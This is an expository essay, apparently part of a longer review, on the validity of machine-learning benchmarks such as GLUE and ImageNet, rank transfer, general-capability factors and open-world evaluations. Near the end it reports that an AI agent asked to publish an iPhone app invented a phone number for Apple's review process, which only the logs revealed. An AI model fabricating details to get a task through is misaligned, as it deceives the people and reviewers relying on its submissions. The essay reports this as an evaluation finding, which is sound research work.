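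Raji and colleagues write that GLUE's tasks came from 30 proposals in an informal survey of colleagues, but the roughly 30 proposals were for SuperGLUE and came from a public call. Wang and colleagues dropped many of them because of licences, complicated formats or tasks that models already did well. GLUE itself reused existing datasets that language researchers had "implicitly agreed upon" as challenging and interesting. The error does little to weaken the argument, since researchers selected tasks for both benchmarks by what they found interesting and practical, and nobody started from an account of what understanding consists of.

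GLUE can show whether a model carries knowledge from one task to another, even if its tasks were chosen for convenience. Raji and colleagues object to calling this general language understanding, partly because the tasks mix knowledge of English with knowledge of the world. Once learned, a feature of English such as negation can be used in any text, but knowledge of the world has no limit, so nine tasks can cover only a small and arbitrary part of it.

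Critics also question how representative the data is. *No Classification without Representation* (2017) traced the country of origin for a sample of ImageNet's 14 million images. About 45% came from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India. ImageNet's creators had tried to widen the collection by translating their searches into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. Other researchers found that searches in Hindi would have produced very different pictures, even for ordinary words like "spice". Individual categories are skewed too. The blue jay, an American species, appears in 62% of the images labelled "jay", so a model can do well on that category while being poor at recognizing jays from other continents.

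Where ImageNet's images come from undermines the description of it as a map of the entire world of objects, though only measurement can show how much worse a model does on images from elsewhere. GLUE is more obviously limited, because all its tasks are in English.

The last part of the argument is about how people use the scores. The computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff pointed out in 2012 that 80% accuracy may be enough for classifying irises, but that judging whether a mushroom is safe to eat requires 99% or more. An average over many tasks therefore combines percentages that mean different things. Benchmarks have always steered research, often on purpose. The US government spent more than \$6.5 million on the FERET face recognition programme because the Department of Defense wanted the technology. A benchmark for "vision" or "language" has no such customer to judge whether the winning system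 works, so people treat success on it as a claim about the whole field. Companies then use that claim in advertising, as Microsoft did with DeBERTa. The Chinese company Baidu even cheated on ImageNet to make its products look better.

### Why more data would not settle it

Raji and colleagues reject the idea of fixing or enlarging these benchmarks. They compare them to a museum in a children's book that claims to contain everything in the world. At the end of his visit, Grover opens a door marked "Everything Else" and finds himself outdoors. Raji and colleagues argue that adding more rooms would not have helped the museum contain everything.

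A benchmark's finite size does not by itself stop it from representing something much larger. Pollsters can learn about millions of people by interviewing a thousand because they have defined the population and know how they sampled it. Wallach and colleagues make this a condition of measurement in general. If nobody has specified the population, there is no reason to expect the results to hold beyond the data at hand. No one has a list of all the occasions on which people understand language, or a rule for how much each should count. Adding photographs from India would improve a test of recognising everyday objects in Indian and American photographs, because that population is reasonably clear, but it would not make ImageNet a test of vision in general, for which no one has defined the population.

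Raji and colleagues would limit benchmarks to concrete tasks in a stated setting, and they recommend other methods for broader questions. In a test suite, researchers write examples to cover each type of problem, including types that rarely appear in collected data. In an audit, they compare a system's performance across groups of people. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru audited commercial face-analysis systems in 2018 and found the highest error rates for darker-skinned women, which the overall scores had hidden. Researchers can also change one detail of an input, such as the social group a sentence mentions, and see whether the output changes. In ablation, they remove parts of a system one at a time to find out which matter, which guards against the kind of mistaken credit that Liao and colleagues describe for PPO. Raji and colleagues also recommend reporting energy use, memory requirements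 and how stable a model is when its training data changes slightly.

*Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) examined 200 papers from leading language, vision and medical imaging conferences between 2017 and 2021. Of these, 195 evaluated a model. Few of the papers reported separate results for different groups, and none analysed fairness.

The drawback of these methods is that they seldom identify a best system. Raji and colleagues regard that as an advantage, since they want researchers to learn where systems fail. A hospital that needs a system for a specific task can compare two lists of errors and choose the system whose errors are more acceptable. It is harder to see how a researcher with a new training method, and no particular use for it, could use such lists to show that the method is better than the old one. Bowman and Dahl's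 repairs are intended for researchers in that position.

### Different faults under the same names

Raji and colleagues treat construct validity as part of external validity, whereas the experimental tradition separates the two. Hutchinson and colleagues relate internal validity to evaluations of a learning algorithm and external validity to evaluations of an application, and mention construct validity separately. These differences in terminology do not reflect rival camps, since Raji also co-wrote *Are We Learning Yet?*, which uses only the internal and external categories.

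Anglin uses the experimental types of validity to separate faults that Liao and colleagues group together, placing wrong labels under construct validity and small test sets under statistical validity.

| Fault | Category in Liao and colleagues | Experimental type | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers tune the new method more than the old one | Internal | Internal validity | Equal tuning |
| The test set is too small to separate two models | Internal | Statistical conclusion validity | More examples |
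| The labels are wrong | Internal | Construct validity | New labels |
| Models rely on a cue that happens to accompany the right answer | External | Construct validity | Examples without the cue |
| A method's lead disappears on other data | External | External validity | More datasets, or a narrower claim |

A research group that knows only that its benchmark has an "internal" problem might make the test set ten times larger. That would help if the test set had been too small. If the group had tuned one method harder than the other, it would just get a more precise estimate of a lead that came from the tuning. If wrong instructions had led annotators to mislabel examples, the new examples would have the same errors.

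The "external" category has a similar problem. More datasets can reveal that a method's lead does not transfer but, as with the three X-ray collections, not a flaw that they all share. A version of the equation for height shows why. Write the score of model $m$ on benchmark $j$ as

$$s_{mj} = c_m + b_m + e_{mj}$$

where $c_m$ is the ability of interest, $b_m$ is what the model gains from a misleading cue present in every benchmark, and $e_{mj}$ is whatever is peculiar to one benchmark. Averaging over many benchmarks makes the last term shrink towards zero. The average approaches $c_m + b_m$, and the cue stays in it like the shoes in the height readings.

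When researchers treat agreement between benchmarks as a sign of validity, a shared flaw can make the benchmarks look more valid. Suppose a model's score on each of two benchmarks is the sum of three independent terms: the ability being measured, the model's use of a cue present in both benchmarks, and an error specific to that benchmark. Each term has a variance of 1 across models. Without the cue, the scores would correlate at $1/2$. With it they correlate at $2/3$, because models that exploit the cue do well on both benchmarks.

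Anglin recounts a case in which researchers announced that they could detect criminals from photographs of their faces. Their pictures of non-criminals came from personal and professional websites, where people usually smile, and their pictures of criminals were formal identity photographs, where people usually don't. The system had learned to detect smiles, and any further collection from the same two kinds of source would have seemed to confirm the finding.

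In the experimental tradition, *mono-method bias* means relying on one way of measuring something, and the remedy is to measure the same thing by a different method. Anglin's example is a study of how long American schools taught remotely during the COVID-19 pandemic. The researchers first ran a text classifier on school websites, then checked their main findings against mobile phone data, which could not be affected by the classifier's mistakes in reading a web page. GLUE's nine tasks all require a model to label or rate written sentences, so a tenth task of that kind would be a weaker check than testing whether a model can follow spoken directions through a building.

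## Whether results carry over, and whether general ability can be measured

A defender of benchmarks can accept that 85% accuracy on ImageNet is no guide to accuracy on X-rays, and still think that ImageNet is useful for comparing methods. Someone who proposes a new method wants to know whether it beats the old one. If the method that wins on ImageNet would also win on other data, the comparison is sound, whatever the scores were. On this view, wrong labels and odd categories do harm only if they favour one method over another. The defence assumes only what Liao and colleagues call algorithm transfer.

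### Lower scores in the same order

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they went back to the photo-sharing site Flickr, looked for pictures from about the same years and paid crowdworkers to check them under the original instructions. The new test sets contained 10,000 images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10.

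They then tested models from a decade of research. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, where the loss amounted to about five years of progress. But the order of the models barely moved. ResNet-152 came 21st on both ImageNet test sets, with 78.3% on the old one and 67.0% on the new. Across all the models, the new accuracy followed a straight line (in percent):

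$$\text{acc}_{\text{new}} = 1.11 \cdot \text{acc}_{\text{old}} - 20.2$$

On ImageNet, each point gained on the old test set corresponded to a gain of 1.11 points on the new one, and on CIFAR-10 the gain was 1.69 points. If the drop had come from researchers gradually fitting their models to the old test images, the newest models should have lost the most on the new images, but they lost the least. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. They could bring the ImageNet scores back almost exactly to their original level by keeping only the easiest candidate images.

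The new pictures still came from the same website and belonged to the same categories, and the models had learned from the original training images. Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) deliberately removed these similarities in *ImageNot*. Their dataset has 1,000 categories with 1,000 pictures each, like ImageNet, but the categories are all different and the pictures come from a huge collection of captioned web images. A program matched pictures to categories by their captions and nobody checked the results, so the labels are much less reliable than ImageNet's.

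Salaudeen and Hardt trained nine well-known architectures (neural network designs) from scratch on this data. They gave each the same tuning budget so that they could not keep adjusting a model until it gave the result they expected. The nine ranked in exactly the same order as on ImageNet, although their accuracies were lower, at about 40% to 60% compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet.

They also report that the gains match in size on the two datasets, but this depends on whether gains are measured by accuracy or by errors. The best model's accuracy is about 1.5 times AlexNet's on both datasets, but it removes about two thirds of AlexNet's errors on ImageNet and only a third on ImageNot. This is a minor objection because wrong labels limit how far errors can fall on ImageNet, but the ranking of the models is the more robust finding.

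Some of the nine are nearly tied on ImageNet, so an exact match in their rankings is partly luck. When Salaudeen and Hardt repeated training on CIFAR-10, the error bars of most of the best models overlapped. Their result is good evidence that ImageNet ranks large improvements correctly, but much weaker evidence that a model leading by a tenth of a point is better.

### Where the order breaks down

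ImageNot, though strange, still consists of pictures from the web. In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) chose six datasets that specialists had assembled for practical purposes: animals photographed by camera traps, eye disease, melanoma, proteins in human cells, diseased cassava leaves and satellite images. Schmidt had also worked on the rebuilt ImageNet test set.

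Fang and colleagues took 19 models with ImageNet accuracies from 57% to 83%, trained them further on each of six datasets and tuned them extensively. Over the whole range, models with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to do better on these datasets. Among models above 70%, most of the link disappeared. A gain of ten points on ImageNet corresponded to a gain of about three points on the protein images, one on the camera traps, and half a point or less on the other four datasets.

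On the eye disease task, models still had room to improve when their scores levelled off, unlike on MNIST, where the task is easy and models have nothing left to gain. The winners of a public contest had scored 0.936, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the clinicians' labels. Fang and colleagues improved their own models with extra data, larger images and more varied distortions of the training pictures, but a better ImageNet architecture still gave no advantage. With these changes, ResNet-50 reached 0.896 and the much deeper ResNet-152 reached 0.890.

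The chest X-ray result that Liao and colleagues cited is harder to interpret. In *CheXtransfer*, Ke, Ellsworth and colleagues (2021) trained 16 architectures on the 224,316 X-rays of CheXpert and compared their ranking with the one on ImageNet. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.06 for models pretrained on ImageNet and 0.08 for models trained from scratch.

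The correlation of 0.06 for the pretrained models is weak evidence. Those models all scored between 0.853 and 0.866, on a scale where 0.5 is random guessing, and each score had a margin of error of about 0.013, so the models could hardly be ranked. The models trained from scratch ranged from 0.814 to 0.866, a gap too large to be due to chance, and their ranking still did not match the ImageNet ranking. Architectures found by automated search for good ImageNet performance typically did worse than older ones, which suggests that the search had fitted ImageNet too closely. With only 16 models, however, a measured correlation of 0.08 is compatible with a true one of about 0.5.

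These results don't contradict ImageNot. ImageNet and ImageNot both contain about a million web pictures in a thousand categories, while Fang and colleagues' datasets have between 2 and 28 categories and at most 46,372 training images. The datasets differ in source, size and number of categories, so nobody yet knows which of these differences matters. Earlier work found that ImageNet rankings transfer almost perfectly to 12 other datasets, but Fang and colleagues found that all 12 came from the web.

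Evidence from medical records supports the defence more than evidence from medical images does. In *Rethinking How We Evaluate Methodological Progress in Health AI*, Pollet and McDermott (2026) re-implemented 12 prediction algorithms and trained them on two collections of intensive-care records. For each collection they used 10 tasks that matter to clinicians, such as predicting organ failure or death, and 10 random ones. Each random task was to predict whether an arbitrary code would appear in a patient's record within an arbitrary time.

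The twelve algorithms form 66 pairs, and 76% to 92% of these kept the same order between any two of the four settings, compared with 50% expected by chance. The same algorithm came first in all four settings, and the same three came last. The top algorithm combined a version of gradient-boosted trees, a technique older than most of its competitors, with a newer way of representing the records.

These are averages over ten tasks. On single clinical tasks, 15.2% of comparisons in one collection and 16.7% in the other went against the average, compared with 8.3% and 10.9% on random tasks. A researcher looking for generally good methods could therefore skip much of the work of designing realistic tasks, but a hospital interested in one particular task would have roughly a one-in-six chance of picking the worse of two algorithms. Pollet and McDermott call their conclusions about transfer between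 datasets preliminary because they had only two datasets.

When Freiesleben and Zezulka apply their scheme of stated assumptions to ImageNet, wider conclusions require more assumptions. Extending a conclusion from ImageNet-like pictures to other benchmarks requires assuming that performance holds up across related datasets and metrics. A conclusion about image classification in general also requires assuming that the benchmark captures what is essential to the task. They compare these steps to the spans of a bridge, since a single failure can bring down the whole inference.

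They conclude that ImageNet supports claims about how models rank but not about their absolute scores, and that rankings are enough to track engineering progress. One reason to distrust the scores is the competition's top-5 rule, which gives a model five guesses per picture. If the picture shows a miniature schnauzer, a list with the right breed counts as correct even if it also includes "tiger" and "shovel", while a list of other schnauzers and street objects counts as wrong even if the dog is standing in a street.

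Their verdict on rankings is too generous by their own standard. They treat essentially every way of testing image classification as relevant, which must include X-rays and photographs of retinas, but the studies they cite for stable rankings used web pictures. Their scheme's remedy is to narrow the conclusion. ImageNet has been a good guide to which methods best recognise things in everyday photographs. For specialist images, it was useful during the large early improvements and much less so afterwards. Liao and colleagues describe this levelling off under learning problem transfer.

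### One ability or many?

Raji and colleagues argued that a benchmark score cannot establish general ability. The further claim that the systems have no general ability needs separate evidence. A badly designed history exam, for example, can't show whether a student knows history.

Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss a similar hasty conclusion from low scores. In a 2017 contest, researchers submitted 160 models to predict outcomes for 15-year-olds, such as their school grades, and even the best models were only modestly better than guessing the average. Researchers would have to rule out that the survey was too small or missed relevant facts before concluding that lives are unpredictable.

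Creators who claim that their benchmark measures general ability would have to supply the argument that Raji and colleagues found missing. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 conference articles that introduced benchmarks for language models. In 78.2% of the articles, the creators defined what they wanted to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, so only about 41% of the articles started from a widely accepted definition. The creators chose any test items at random from a defined set in only 17.1% of the articles, and relied entirely on data that was easy to get in 12.3%. They used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models in 16.0%. They gave some evidence of construct validity in 53.4%, though this could be only a suggestion that the design better reflected users' intentions.

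Building a test from readily available material can bias it in ways its creators don't notice. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that uses numbers that keep the arithmetic simple because students take it without calculators. A model's success on AIME questions would therefore not predict how well it handles larger numbers.

The percentages are approximate. When two reviewers read the same article, their agreement beyond chance was only about 0.52, where 1 is perfect. The review also weights obscure and famous benchmarks equally.

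Another approach is to look for general ability in the scores themselves. If models that are good at coding are usually also good at chemistry and geography, one ability may explain all three. Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. The high correlation within categories is what convergent validity requires. But the correlation across categories is nearly as high, which casts some doubt on discriminant validity. If scores on a mathematics benchmark follow coding scores almost as closely as they follow other mathematics scores, the benchmark may not measure anything specific to mathematics.

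In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch AI looked for the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models. This sum, the first *principal component*, accounted for about half the variance, and its weights were all positive. A weaker second component separated models good at working as agents from models good at vision and mathematics. The five models at the agent end were all versions of Anthropic's Claude.

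Epoch AI contrasts two explanations for the large component. In a "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on all the tasks, so improving it raises every score. In a "contingent" world, the skills are unrelated, but companies work on all of them at once because customers want them. Both worlds would produce much the same scores. The Claude component is slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents and its models of that period were not exceptional at advanced mathematics.

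Correlations can also come from the calendar. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering many years correlate more strongly, because models from different years differ on almost any task. Suppose that coding and chemistry are unrelated skills, and that among models of the same year the scores on each have a standard deviation of 5 points. Over three years the average score on both rises from 30 to 50 to 70. The variance between years is then about 267, the variance within a year is 25, and with equal numbers of models from each year the correlation is

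$$r = \frac{267}{267 + 25} \approx 0.91$$

even though among models of any single year it is zero.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) adds other possible causes, including overlapping training data and companies' efforts to do well on known benchmarks. When Krakauer analyzed shorter periods, the first component of scores on four benchmarks explained 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 64% among four models released after September 2024, when companies had begun to build models that reason at length. The drop is weak evidence that a general factor is breaking up, because the samples are so small. With four models there can be at most three components, so the first would explain at least a third of the variance even if the scores were random.

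Size is another candidate, since larger models tend to do better on most tests. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed the scores of 4,395 language models on 19 tasks from a collection called BIG-Bench Hard. A standard factor model is

$$B = LF + E$$

where $B$ contains the scores, $F$ each model's unobserved abilities, $L$ how strongly each task depends on each ability, and $E$ the errors. Kearns found one dominant factor, which explained 72% of the variance that the tasks share and tended to be higher in larger models.

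Kearns's own *structured capabilities model* makes two changes. It lets a model's size influence its abilities, and it replaces each score $b$ by a rescaled version of

$$\log\frac{b - c}{1 - b}$$

where $c$ is the score expected from guessing. On questions with four options, a rise from 90% to 95% then counts for more than a rise from 50% to 60%. This analysis produced three main factors, with 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. Kearns associates them with simple counting and parsing, with semantic intuition such as spotting sarcasm, and with keeping track of several steps. Kearns concludes that the single general factor was really a stand-in for size.

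The thesis's other results undermine that conclusion. With the rescaling alone, without a term for size, Kearns got almost the same three factors (41%, 37% and 14%), so the rescaling split the dominant factor. When Kearns subtracted the effect of size from the scores, the average correlation between tasks fell only from 0.64 to 0.48. The model also allows its factors to correlate, and psychologists often place a general ability above several correlated factors. Kearns's method predicted scores on held-out tasks somewhat better than a rival method, but the difference could easily be chance ($p = 0.64$), and about 70% of it came from a single task.

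The correlations are real and useful for predicting how a model will do on another benchmark of a familiar kind, but they do not show what causes them. Psychologists have had the same argument since 1904, when Charles Spearman proposed a general intelligence to explain why people's scores on different tests correlate. Godfrey Thomson replied in 1916 that such correlations also arise when different tests draw on overlapping sets of smaller abilities.

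Unlike psychologists, AI researchers could train a model on one skill, keep everything else fixed and see whether apparently unrelated skills improve. Epoch AI suggests a check that takes less compute, which is to find an unusual benchmark that no model has been trained on and see whether its scores correlate with the general component. However, outsiders rarely know what a model was trained on, so they can't easily tell which benchmarks would be unusual for it.

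### Watching a system do one real job

The benchmarks in these analyses mostly contain tasks that a computer can grade. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) argues that this can make scores too high or too low. A task precise enough for automatic grading is also easy to train for, so a score can overstate what a system can do elsewhere. A score can also be too low if the system fails for an irrelevant reason, such as being blocked by a website's check that visitors are human.

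One proposal is to supplement benchmarks with *open-world evaluations*, in which a system takes on one or a few long tasks, usually in a real setting. People may help it past obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested, and evaluators study the record of what it did instead of relying on a single score. The category is loose, and an evaluation need not have all of these features.

For their first trial, Kapoor and colleagues asked an AI agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. It had to write the program, publish a privacy policy, complete Apple's forms and get the app through review. The agent succeeded, with one avoidable intervention after it lost track of some stored credentials. The trial cost about \$1,000. Only \$25 of that went on developing the app, and the rest went on repeatedly checking whether Apple had finished its review. The logs also showed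 that the agent had invented a phone number for the review process, which a test of the finished app would have missed.

A trial in which an agent publishes an app is much better evidence that it can do so than a coding score, because the trial tests the task itself. It also fits Raji and colleagues' demand for concrete tasks in a stated setting. But a single success is weak evidence of reliability, since an agent that succeeds only once in five attempts could still pass one trial. Human help can also make it unclear how much the agent did by itself. Repeating the trial a year later would not give a fair comparison, because the agent might find more help online.

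Kapoor and colleagues accept that the method cannot reliably rank systems. With so few runs, results can vary more between attempts by the same agent than between two different agents.
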